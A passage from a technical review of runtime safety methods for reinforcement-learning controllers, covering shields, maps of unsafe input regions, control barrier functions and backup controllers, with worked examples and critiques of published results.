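Until recently, using a probabilistic shield took a good deal of programming. Pranger and Könighofer's tool Tempest computes such shields, but users had to extract the results and connect them to their training software themselves. With their new library, TempestPy, this takes a few lines of Python. A companion collection of grid worlds, MiniGridSafe, generates the model automatically.

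Agents trained on a slippery path beside lava, with five runs per setting. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% rarely fell in. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. In a second world with a patrolling opponent, the shielded agent consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to.

In these worlds the shield's model matches the environment exactly, because the toolkit derives one from the other. The results therefore show that the toolkit works, but they provide little evidence about shields with imperfect models. For any other environment, users have to write the model by hand, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The toolkit also stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

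### How far a shield fills the gap

A shield lets a deployer run a policy that failed verification without changing it, as long as the system starts outside the losing set. The deployer also needs a trustworthy model of the environment.

Suppose the designer of the grid's shield didn't know that the wheels slip. The shield permits the robot to enter the top middle tile. The robot slips twice while trying to leave and breaks the rule, even though the shield worked as designed. Worse, a shield built the way Alshiekh and colleagues describe would stop protecting the robot after the first slip, because it treats the game as won and permits every action once something happens that the model rules out. A deployer would do better to treat such an event as an alarm and switch to another safeguard.

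Alshiekh and colleagues reply that a model is unavoidable, since without one nobody can know which actions are unsafe in which states. They add that the model can be rough, because it only has to cover what matters for safety. It may include events that never happen, as long as it also includes every safety-relevant event that does. A designer who suspects that the wheels might slip can add slipping to the model, and the shield will then ban hot tiles.

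Unlike a step-wise verifier, a shield requires a model of the environment's dynamics but does not require analysing the network. It is therefore much better suited to a large network in a simple environment, such as the water tank, than to a small network on a crowded pavement.

Another objection is that a safe action may be useless for the task. For example, a policy might be trained to drive a robot from the top left of the grid to the middle right by way of the top right corner. In the top middle, the shield replaces "east" with "west". Back at the top left, the policy proposes "east" again, and the robot goes back and forth forever without breaking the rule. "South" would have been just as safe and would have led to the centre, one step from the target, but the table of permitted moves doesn't show which safe move is better.

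A rule against loops, like the one Kim and colleagues used, can break this pattern. Letting the policy rank its actions can also help, because the shield can then take the policy's second choice instead of an arbitrary action. Neither remedy guarantees that the robot reaches its target. Sometimes the rule itself makes the task impossible, and then no replacement action will help.

A policy trained without a shield may also end up in states it never encountered in training, because the shield's replacement actions take it there. It may choose poorly in those states, but the shield still checks its choices, so performance suffers rather than safety. The loss in performance can be small for a competent policy, as it was for the sighted robot policies of Kim and colleagues.

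A policy trained with the shield on gets used to it but may come to depend on it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent can learn to propose unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them with rewarding safe ones, so the shield has to stay on after training. Updating the shield can also lower rewards, because the agent is in effect facing a new environment. Brorholt and colleagues saw this in three of their environments. In one, where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave a final policy with a reward of −10.7 and 9.7% unsafe episodes, while updating every 1,500 episodes gave a reward of 6.2 and 3.7% unsafe episodes. In the gravity environment, though, frequent updates produced the safer policy, so a developer has to find a suitable schedule for each system by experiment.

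## Mapping unsafe regions and correcting the policy only there

An ordinary shield checks every action a policy proposes, although most are usually fine. If a deployer knew exactly which inputs lead the policy to break its rule, the shield could stay off for all the others. A counterexample identifies only one such input, so researchers have built tools that search for all of them.

### Every violating input instead of one

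A yes-or-no verifier determines whether any x in X has π(x) in Y. Enumeration means finding the whole set of such inputs:

Γ = { x in X : π(x) is in Y }

For the toy network with the rule y ≤ 0.4, Γ is the interval between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 20% of the permitted inputs. Mathematicians call Γ the preimage of Y, so papers on "preimage approximation" deal with the same problem. Some researchers enumerate the inputs that obey the rule instead. The choice of set matters only when the method is approximate.

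Marzari and colleagues, who introduced the counting version of the problem in 2023, solve it exactly with an ordinary verifier. They run the verifier twice on each piece of the input space, once to look for an input that breaks the rule and once to look for one that obeys it. If only one kind exists, the piece needs no further splitting. If both exist, they cut the piece in half and repeat.

On the toy network, ten rounds of halving leave two unsettled pieces, one around 0.4 and one around 0.6, together covering about 0.2% of the inputs. More rounds shrink these pieces but never remove them, because repeated halving never cuts exactly at 0.4 or 0.6. Rounding the inputs to a fixed number of decimals guarantees that the procedure ends.

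With more inputs, the border between safe and unsafe is a surface instead of two points, and it passes through far more pieces. If a program cuts each of nine inputs into only ten parts, a flat border can run through about 10⁸ pieces. The exact counter took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

A fast exact method is unlikely to exist. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are instead of whether one exists. The network built earlier from a 3-SAT formula outputs 0 exactly on the inputs that encode a solution, so counting those inputs counts the formula's solutions. Counting 3-SAT solutions is among the hardest problems in #P, and Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is too. A complete map of Γ would also give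 the count, so computing the map is #P-hard. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would show whether the count is zero, which would solve 3-SAT.

In that construction, the violating inputs are isolated points with no volume. Practical methods get around the hardness result because their maps only have to cover most of the volume and can leave such points out, but this also means they can miss dangerous inputs.

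If only the size of Γ matters, a program called CountingProVe can estimate it. It samples violating inputs, cuts the space at their median, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. After s cuts, each violating input remains with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the count by 2ˢ gives the right answer on average, however poor the cuts were. To get a lower bound, the program divides each estimate by 2^β and takes the smallest result from t repetitions. The bound is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt), which is under 1% for the values used, β = 0.02 and t = 350.

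They ran it on a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system that many researchers use as a benchmark. After about four hours, it put the share of violating inputs between 0.45% and 5.01%. But a running system can't use that range to detect when the policy is unreliable.

### ε-ProVe: sampling one region at a time

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, gave up certainty in return for speed. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, keeps a list of regions to check, which at first contains only the whole input space. It then repeats four steps:

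1. Take a region from the list and draw n random inputs from it.
2. Run the network on all of them.
3. If every output obeys the rule, label the region safe. If every output breaks it, label the region unsafe.
4. If the results are mixed, cut the region in half along one input and put both halves on the list.

The algorithm stops when the list is empty or the remaining regions have shrunk to a minimum width, ε, in every direction. It doesn't count leftover mixed regions as safe.

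On the toy network, the samples from [0, 1] are mixed, and so are those from [0, 0.5]. All samples from [0, 0.25] obey the rule, so that region is safe. The algorithm keeps splitting [0.25, 0.5] and soon labels [0.25, 0.375] safe and [0.4375, 0.5] unsafe.

The number of samples follows from a short argument. Suppose that more than a fraction 1 − R of a region's inputs break the rule. Then each random input obeys it with a probability below R, and all n obey it with a probability below Rⁿ. For this to hold in m regions at once with overall confidence α, the algorithm needs

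n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

With R = 99.5%, α = 99.9% and 10,000 regions, n is 3,216, and the researchers used 3,500. For a single region, n would be 1,379, so n grows slowly with the number of regions. It doesn't depend on the size of the network.

ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds on a two-input network that had taken the exact counter 234 minutes. It placed 78.5% of the inputs in safe regions, and the exact figure was 79.1%.

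The guarantee still allows the policy to break the rule on up to 0.5% of the inputs in each "safe" region, which is a lot for a well-trained policy. The Jumping World policies broke their rule on only 0.05% to 0.09% of all inputs. A policy that breaks the rule on 0.05% of inputs has about a 17% chance of obeying it on all of the first 3,500 samples. ε-ProVe would then label the entire input space safe and stop. The resulting map would be within the stated tolerance but useless for locating the violations.

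Their theorem also guarantees that the safe regions cover most of the truly safe inputs, but only if R is greater than 1 − ε^d, where d is the number of input dimensions. With five dimensions and R = 99.5%, ε would have to be more than a third of each dimension's range. The guarantee also requires safe areas at least three times as wide as ε, which would be wider than the whole range, so it cannot apply in this case. Users have to measure the coverage by sampling instead.

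### PREMAP and RF-ProVe

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the certainty of formal verification. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, as α,β-CROWN does, but uses the lines to find the inputs that lead to a given output instead of bounding the outputs.

In the toy network, b = ReLU(x − 0.5) is never negative, so y = x − 2b is at most x. Therefore y can exceed 0.4 only if x does, and the interval from 0.4 to 1 contains every violating input. This interval is an over-approximation of Γ. Lower bounds on y give an under-approximation, which contains only violating inputs. The best straight-line lower bound here is y ≥ 0, so the under-approximation is empty at first.

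A single cut at 0.5 makes both approximations exact. On the left half, y = x, so y exceeds 0.4 when x is above 0.4, and on the right half, y = 1 − x, so y exceeds 0.4 when x is below 0.6. Halving never reaches this answer because its pieces can end only at its cuts, whereas PREMAP's pieces end where a line crosses the limit.

With more inputs, the lines become planes and the pieces become polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. PREMAP uses random samples to estimate where its approximation is furthest from the true set, and cuts there next. The samples affect only where it cuts, so the guarantee doesn't depend on them. A successor, PREMAP2, cuts more effectively and computes tighter bounds. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) reports that PREMAP2 can also handle convolutional networks, which are often used on images.

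*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which uses sampling like ε-ProVe but finds its regions with decision trees. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many small trees to predict the labels. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes that seem to contain only inputs from the set it is mapping, draws fresh samples in any box that has too few, and discards the box if a single sample falls outside the set. Without this second round of sampling, the error on a simulated moon landing task was 3.54% instead of 0.3%.

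In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare these methods using figures from the RF-ProVe paper. The two tasks are VCAS, another aircraft collision avoidance system, and Dubins Rejoin, a harder aerospace task. Coverage is the share of the target set that the map contains, and error is the share of the map that lies outside the target set.

| Task | Method | Time | Coverage | Error | Pieces |
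|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 6,352 s | 100% | 0% | 131 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 12.8 s | 90.8% | 0% | 15 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 0.65 s | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 0.3 s | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 656 s | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 |
| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 260 s | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 66 s | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 |

RF-ProVe was about 21,000 times faster than exact enumeration on VCAS, although it stopped at 90% coverage and the exact method didn't. The exact method can't handle networks as large as the one for Dubins Rejoin. On the moon landing task, ε-ProVe was faster than RF-ProVe, taking 12 seconds instead of 59, but it needed 440 boxes and RF-ProVe needed only 42. A shorter list of boxes is easier to search while a robot is moving.

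RF-ProVe's 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. The same calculation gives at most about 87% confidence that all 136 boxes in the Dubins Rejoin map meet the standard. The measured error was still below the 0.5% limit.

The survey calls the target sets unsafe, but the VCAS target was the set of inputs for which the first of nine outputs is highest. The comparison therefore shows how quickly the tools can map a set, not how well they find violations, which may fill a much smaller part of the input space.

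The danger of 90% coverage also depends on which inputs are mapped. If a deployer maps the violating inputs, a tenth of them are missing from the map, and the system will apply the policy to them unchecked. If the deployer maps the safe inputs and distrusts everything else, the gap only causes some unnecessary checks. So if the map will be incomplete, it should be a map of the safe inputs.

### Using the map to switch a shield on and off

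Even a perfect map of unsafe regions only lists inputs. It shows when to correct the policy but contains no safe action, so something else has to provide the correction.

In verification-guided shielding, the design that Corsi and colleagues proposed in 2024, a shield provides it. They prepare the system in five steps:

1. ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that are unsafe.
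2. A complete verifier, Marabou, checks every probably safe region. If it finds a counterexample, the region moves to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering program merges neighbouring unsafe regions into larger ones. In Particle World there were about 60,000 on average, too many to search at every step. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. Another program writes the remaining regions as a logical formula and simplifies it.
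5. A synthesis tool builds the shield, which the system then switches on only when the current input lies in an unsafe region.

The second step makes up for the weakness of the first. If Marabou has proved that the policy obeys the rule throughout a region, the shield would allow every action the policy takes there, so switching the shield off in that region doesn't change the policy's actions.

That argument works for rules about a single decision, but not for rules that depend on the past, such as the one Kim and colleagues used to stop their robot from going in loops. The same lidar readings might call for a correction on the third visit to a place but not on the first, and a map of lidar readings can't show that difference.

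The rule also has to account for the losing set. A rule that looks only one second ahead would switch on the car's shield too late to prevent a crash.

### How much time the map saves

Corsi and colleagues wanted a map of unsafe regions because their shield was slow. With the shield always on, a run in Particle World took 31 to 40 times as long as without it, although the shield overrode only 5% to 11% of actions.

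Even that share of overrides is surprisingly high, since the same policies collided in well under 1% of cases without a shield, and in Particle World a move that breaks the collision rule hits an obstacle immediately. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a blocked policy may have repeatedly proposed the same forbidden move from the same place, or the shield may have been stricter than necessary.

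The table shows the results for five policies on each task. Cost is the running time relative to the same policy without a shield.

| Policies | Cost, shield always on | Steps with shield on, using map | Cost, using map | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, all five | 31.1–40.0× | 28.6–44.5% | 13.1–21.5× | 40.7–64.8% |
| Mapless Navigation, two of five | 4.4–4.8× | 53.1–61.7% | 3.5–3.6× | 20.5–25.1% |
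| Mapless Navigation, other three | 4.5–4.6× | 1.3–3.4% | 1.5–1.8× | 60.0–71.1% |

The map therefore saved about 41% to 65% of the time in Particle World and 20% to 71% in Mapless Navigation, the lidar robot task. The savings varied a lot between policies trained in the same way, so a deployer can't predict them without making the map.

Searching the map also takes time. For one lidar policy, the shield was on in only 1.3% of steps, which should have reduced the slowdown from a factor of 4.5 to about 1.05, but the measured factor was 1.6. Most of the difference is probably the time spent checking whether each input was in an unsafe region, although differences in run length also affect the figure.

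The safety guarantee is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check in Mapless Navigation to save time, so they relied on ε-ProVe's sampling alone. The three policies with the lowest final costs ran without a shield in more than 96% of steps, in regions nobody had proved safe. Only the Particle World results combine a time saving with a formal check. Even there, the researchers typically counted a wrong action as a violation only if it outscored the alternatives by a certain margin, so a region marked safe could still contain wrong actions that led by less.

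The measurements also leave out the fourth step, because searching the simplified formula was slightly slower than searching the list of regions. The method as tested has four steps.

Making the map took much longer than building the shield. In Particle World, ε-ProVe needed four to eight minutes per policy and Marabou needed 1.4 to 2.3 hours, on a cluster with 160 processors. Synthesising the shield took under three seconds. The policy was tiny, with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units. Anyone who retrains the policy can keep the shield but has to make a new map, because unsafe regions move during training.

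The 40-fold slowdown may also be less serious than it sounds. It is measured against the running time of a very small network, and the researchers chose to put 1,000 temporal-logic formulas in the shield. With a much larger network, the same shield would add proportionally less to the running time, while the map would be far harder to compute. Mapping unsafe regions is therefore most practical for small networks, where a deployer can often tolerate the delay of leaving the shield on. It makes most sense when a small policy runs on a cheap onboard computer and the shield is slow.

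Since the safe action still comes from the shield, the deployer needs the same model of the environment as before.

### Control barrier functions

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, combined a map of unsafe regions with a method from control engineering. A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or more in a chosen safe set C and negative outside it. For h to qualify, every state in C must have some available action for which

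dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall quickly while h is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the system approaches the edge of C. If α(h) = h, then h can decay no faster than e⁻ᵗ, so it never drops below zero.

For a robot near an obstacle, they use

h = (distance to the obstacle)² − (safe distance)²

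Suppose the safe distance is 0.5 metres, α(h) = h, and the robot drives straight at the obstacle at speed v from a distance D. Then h falls at a rate of 2Dv, and the condition limits v to (D² − 0.25)/(2D). The limit is 0.375 m/s at one metre, about 0.09 m/s at 0.6 metres, and zero at 0.5 metres.

The policy proposes a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. The correction layer adds a change to each, Δv and Δω, and picks the smallest pair that works:

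minimise (Δv)² + (Δω)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) for the action (v + Δv, ω + Δω)

If the proposed action already meets the condition, both changes are zero. If the policy proposes 0.3 m/s, the layer leaves that speed unchanged at one metre but cuts it by about 0.21 m/s at 0.6 metres. The calculation has only two unknowns, so it can run at every step, and the robot doesn't have to look up its input in a long list of regions.

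The researchers use the map to set the safe distance. During training, they record the situations in which the robot collides. Afterwards, they write a safety rule by hand for the area around each one, and ε-ProVe maps the unsafe regions there. They then set the safe distance to whichever is larger, a fixed threshold based on sensor precision or the squared distance from the robot to the centre of an unsafe region.

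As printed, this formula is strange because the required clearance grows as the robot moves away from the unsafe region. A robot three metres from the centre would have to stay nine metres from every obstacle. They treat the safe distance as a constant when they work out how h changes, so the formula may be a misprint.

### The robot trial

They tested the method in two simulators, one with a Turtlebot 3 indoors among fixed obstacles and one with a water drone subject to drift and sensor noise. In each, they trained policies with three algorithms, and the policies still collided at the end of training. With the correction layer, none collided in 100 test runs, and all reached their targets more often.

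The trial on a real Turtlebot used the three best policies from an algorithm that tries to keep collisions at zero during training. Averaged over ten trajectories, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 100% and the collision rate fell from 24.9% to 0%.

Ten trajectories is a small sample. If the layer had done nothing and the robot still collided a quarter of the time, it would have completed all ten runs without a collision about 6% of the time. With a true collision rate of 10%, it would have done so about 35% of the time. The trial is reasonable evidence that the layer helps, and the simulations support this, but the trial can't show that collisions are impossible.

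The comparison also can't show how much the map contributed, because the researchers tested each policy only with and without the whole layer. A barrier at a fixed safe distance around every detected obstacle would probably have prevented many collisions without a map. Testing that simpler version would have been useful.

### Does a safe correction always exist?

The smallest correction is only useful if some correction meets the condition. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues remove the unsafe regions from the mapped area and state in their Proposition 1 that the remainder is a valid safe set for a control barrier function. They argue that the mapped area is compact, meaning bounded and including its own edges, and that it stays compact after a finite number of closed regions are removed.

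That step is wrong as written. Removing the closed interval [0.4, 0.6] from [0, 1] leaves [0, 0.4) and (0.6, 1], which are not compact because they lack the endpoints 0.4 and 0.6. Removing the regions but keeping their boundaries would solve this.

Even with a correct proof of compactness, Proposition 1 would not show that an action keeping the robot in the safe set always exists. The definition of a control barrier function requires such an action in every state, and compactness describes only the shape of the set. For example, the car's states with a distance of 1 to 100 metres and a speed of 0 to 30 m/s form a compact set. That set includes the state at 10 metres and 20 m/s, where no action can stop the car from hitting the wall.

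A simple argument, which the proposition doesn't include, shows that such an action exists for the Turtlebot. In the robot model, the controller sets the speed directly. If it sets the speed to zero near a fixed obstacle, h stops changing, and dh/dt = 0 always meets the condition when h is zero or more. Stopping also works for any number of obstacles at once. It doesn't work if a person walks towards the robot, or if the sensors first detect an obstacle when it is already closer than the safe distance.

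Another problem with the constraint they print for the Turtlebot is that it contains a term for turning, even though turning doesn't immediately change the robot's distance from anything under their own equations of motion. The term disappears when the obstacle is straight ahead. When the obstacle is off to one side, a correction that relies on turning could satisfy the printed constraint while the robot still approaches too fast.

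The argument about stopping fails for the water drone, because a boat keeps moving when its motors stop. Suppose a wall is one metre to its left, the safe distance is 0.9 metres, and the current is pushing the boat towards the wall at 0.3 m/s. Then h is 0.19 and falls by 0.6 per second, but with α(h) = h the condition allows it to fall by at most 0.19 per second. The correction layer can change the forward speed and the turning rate, but in their model neither immediately affects the distance to a wall directly alongside, so no correction meets the condition even though the boat is still inside the safe set.

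So for the boat, h is not a control barrier function by the paper's definition. The simulated drone never collided in the tests, perhaps because it rarely got into such a position or because the safe distance left room for some drift. To be sure of avoiding the wall, it would have to steer away earlier, while its forward motion could still carry it clear. The barrier condition, however, considers only how h is changing at the current moment.

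## Backup controllers and emergency manoeuvres

The drifting boat's correction layer accounted only for the current moment. A backup controller is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over from the policy and performs the whole escape manoeuvre instead of correcting a single action.

The shields described earlier need the losing set, or an estimate of it, to choose a replacement action. A system with a backup controller only has to check whether that controller could still bring it to safety after the policy's next action, so it doesn't need to compute the losing set.

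### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe with a simple one that engineers trust, and a switching rule determines which is in control. Aerospace engineers call the wider family run-time assurance. Sha's example in a 2001 article was the Boeing 777, which has one controller written specially for it and a second based on the control laws of the older 747. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, name Simplex as one of the ideas behind shielding.

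The switching rule has to act while the backup can still succeed. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the system from there to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, without passing through an unsafe state. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a backup that halts, which avoids a collision only if enough distance is left.

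Every recoverable state is outside the losing set, but some states outside it are unrecoverable because the backup may fail where a better controller would succeed.

For the car, suppose the backup brakes at b m/s², so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If the policy proposes keeping the speed, the car will be v metres closer to the wall a second later and still moving at v. The policy can therefore stay in control only if

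d − v ≥ v²/(2b)

With full braking, b is 5 and the condition becomes d ≥ v + v²/10. That is the same limit the losing set gave, since full braking is the best this car can do. Weaker or slower backups have to take over earlier. At 20 m/s, the distances are:

| Backup | Distance it needs to stop | Takes over below |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking, 5 m/s² | 40 m | 60 m |
| Full braking after a half-second delay | 50 m | 70 m |
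| Gentle braking, 2.5 m/s² | 80 m | 100 m |

All three backups keep the car safe, but the gentle one takes control away from the policy 40 metres earlier than necessary.

### Backups written by a program

An engineer can write the car's backup controller in one line, but many systems have no obvious emergency action. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) automatically generate the backup, a much simpler program that imitates the neural policy.

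One of their examples is a pendulum that has to stay upright. Its state consists of an angle η and an angular velocity ω, and the program has the form

action = θ₁η + θ₂ω

The tool adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ by random search. It simulates the program and moves towards values that make the program's actions resemble the network's, with a large penalty for falling over. In this example it found −12.05 and −5.87.

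Next, the tool tries to prove the program safe by finding a function E of the state with three properties:

- E is above zero in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or less in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

If such a function exists, every run starts with E at zero or less and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. The set of states where E is zero or less is called an inductive invariant.

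When the tool finds no proof, it tries again with a smaller range of starting states. It then looks for a starting state it hasn't covered yet and writes another formula for that state. The finished backup is a short list of formulas, each with its own invariant. A stricter version of the pendulum task needed three formulas. The procedure isn't guaranteed to finish, although it did on every task tested.

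At runtime, the tool predicts the state the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program acts instead. The proof covers only the program, so nobody has to verify the network.

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. On seven tasks the network never failed and the backup never intervened. The table shows five of the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle.

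| Task | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the backup | Steps to settle, network with backup | Steps to settle, backup alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The backup prevented all the failures. It added between 2% and 10% to the running time on every task except the oscillator, where it added 21%. The backup alone was safe but took up to three and a half times as long to settle (last two columns), so the network was worth keeping.

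The proofs apply to a mathematical model of each system, in which time moves in steps and polynomials replace some of the true equations. The tests were also simulations. The absence of failures therefore shows that the method works as designed, but gives little evidence of how well the models match real pendulums and cars.

A fixed backup can also limit how much a learning agent improves. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) start with a hand-written backup and its invariant. They then repeatedly train a network under the current backup's protection and extract an improved backup with a new proof. Every policy during training is safe under the worst behaviour their model allows, and they report better final policies than with a fixed backup.

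### Simulating the escape before each action

An invariant has to cover every state the system might start from. That becomes difficult when the surroundings are part of the state, as they are for a robot that enters unfamiliar buildings. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids this by checking only the state that comes next. At each step, the method does the following:

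1. Predict the state that the policy's action would lead to.
2. Simulate the backup from that state for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a safe resting state without passing through an unsafe one, carry out the policy's action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

Suppose the car is 70 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and a bad policy always proposes keeping the speed. The simulation shows that after one second at that speed, the car would be 50 metres from the wall and could still stop with 10 metres to spare, so the policy stays in control. At 50 metres, another second at constant speed would leave 30 metres, which isn't enough to stop. The backup controller therefore brakes for two seconds, which brings the car to 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s.

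At that point the policy gets control back, because after another second at constant speed the car would have 10 metres left and need exactly 10 to stop. The policy uses up that margin, then the backup brakes for the last two seconds and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

Bastani intended this switching back and forth, so that a running robot can slow down and start running again without stopping completely. The safety proof is short. If the current state is recoverable, the system either takes an action that leads to another recoverable state or follows the backup, whose path to safety the simulation has already confirmed. So if the first state is recoverable, all later ones are too.

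Bastani's check approves an action only after the simulation has reached a safe state, rather than just looking for a crash within the next few seconds. If the simulation length N is too small, the backup takes over more often than necessary, but the car doesn't crash.

A stationary car stays where it is, but a motionless upright pole falls at the slightest touch, so bringing it to rest is not enough. For systems like the pole, Bastani adds a simple controller that keeps correcting the balance, and computes a region around the upright position where this controller always succeeds. The rest of the backup only has to bring the pole into that region.

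The part of the backup controller that steers to a safe state can itself be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the system simulates each recovery manoeuvre before relying on it. If the recovery network is poor, fewer states count as recoverable, so the main policy is allowed fewer actions.

All of this requires a simulator that predicts the real system exactly and sensors that detect every obstacle. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems whose response to an action is partly random.

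### What a learned backup gives up

The guarantee gets weaker when the developer has to learn the dynamics as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) estimates them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error. Simulating the backup then produces a widening band of possible states instead of a single path. A state counts as recoverable if the backup is very likely to succeed from there, so the method guarantees safety only with high probability.

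The guarantee from Goodall and Belardinelli's system, RECREG, depends on how much the developer knows. RECREG trains one policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the chance of ever breaking the safety rule. At each step, the first policy may act only if the risk of a later violation, with the backup in control from then on, is below a small limit. These limits must add up to no more than the total risk the designer accepts. For a total of 1% over 100 steps, each step could get 0.01%. Capping the total prevents the build-up of risk that a fixed threshold for each action allows.

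RECREG has three modes. In exact mode the developer knows the probability of every transition, and the limit on total risk holds from the first step of training.

In model-based mode, the program estimates those probabilities from experience. The guarantee then requires the agent to have tried every action in every state many times. For a task with 100 states, four actions, ten-step episodes and a total risk of 1%, the formula gives about 10¹¹ tries of each action in each state, ignoring a constant factor. This is a worst-case figure, and the agent may need far fewer tries in practice. But some of those tries are the dangerous actions that the backup is supposed to prevent.

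In model-free mode, the program learns the risk of each action directly, without estimating the dynamics. Its estimates eventually become correct, but the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so it offers no protection during early training.

The difference was large in a small version of Pac-Man, where the designers wanted 99% of episodes to be safe:

| Version | Safe episodes | Average reward |
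|---|---|---|
| No shield | 39.6% | 0.99 |
| RECREG, exact | 99.7% | 1.00 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.4% | 0.06 |
| RECREG, model-free | 89.4% | 0.91 |

The model-based version came close to the target but earned almost no reward. The model-free version kept most of the reward but broke the rule in about one episode in ten.

Pac-Man was the hardest case for both learned versions. Each version met its target in five of the nine combinations of task and rule. Apart from the model-free result in Pac-Man, no shortfall was larger than 2.3 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the results match the theory in almost all cases, which is fair only if such small shortfalls count as matches.

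They also built a version for tasks with camera images, in which neural networks learn the dynamics, the policy and the backup. In a simulated driving task with obstacles, it cut the violation rate from 0.084 to 0.004, but the average reward fell from 17.4 to 7.6. They allowed a 1% risk at each step of these 1,000-step episodes. Those limits add up to 1,000%, so they guarantee nothing about a whole episode, and the paper acknowledges that choosing the limits freely gives up the formal guarantee.

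The backup can be trained without losing the guarantee, as in Bastani's method, but the guarantee is no longer certain when the check on the backup also relies on learned estimates.

### Fallbacks in aircraft and driverless cars

Some vehicles in service have automatic fallbacks. None of those described here involves a formally verified neural policy, so they are evidence only about whether a default action is safe.

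The US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic pull-up and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. This is essentially Bastani's check, with a pilot in place of the neural policy.

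Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The designers made it wait until the last moment, because pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting their low-level flying. The air above the aircraft is usually empty, so one manoeuvre is safe almost everywhere.

A car has no such manoeuvre. Driverless cars usually respond to trouble by stopping or pulling over, and either can be the wrong choice.

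On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

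Cruise told the federal road safety regulator in its recall report that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, but the safe action here was to stay still because a person was under the car. Cruise changed the software to keep the car still in such cases.

The taxi's manoeuvre suited the situation its software had inferred, but not the real one. A proof that the car pulls over without hitting anything would not have helped if the proof's model could not represent a person under the car. Always staying still would not be safe either, since a car might have stopped on a railway crossing.

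### When the backup keeps stopping

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) accepts that a system is not useful if it is safe only because it constantly stops.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid and then put new obstacles on its usual route. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. When a fallback replaced its unsafe moves with "stop", it halted permanently in front of them.

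Their own shield uses Dyna-Q, a learning method that keeps a model of the environment and practises in it. When the policy's planned moves are unsafe, the agent pauses to simulate nearby moves with the shield switched on. It updates its estimates of which moves are worthwhile and picks the best one. The fallback remains in place, so a bad estimate can't cause a collision.

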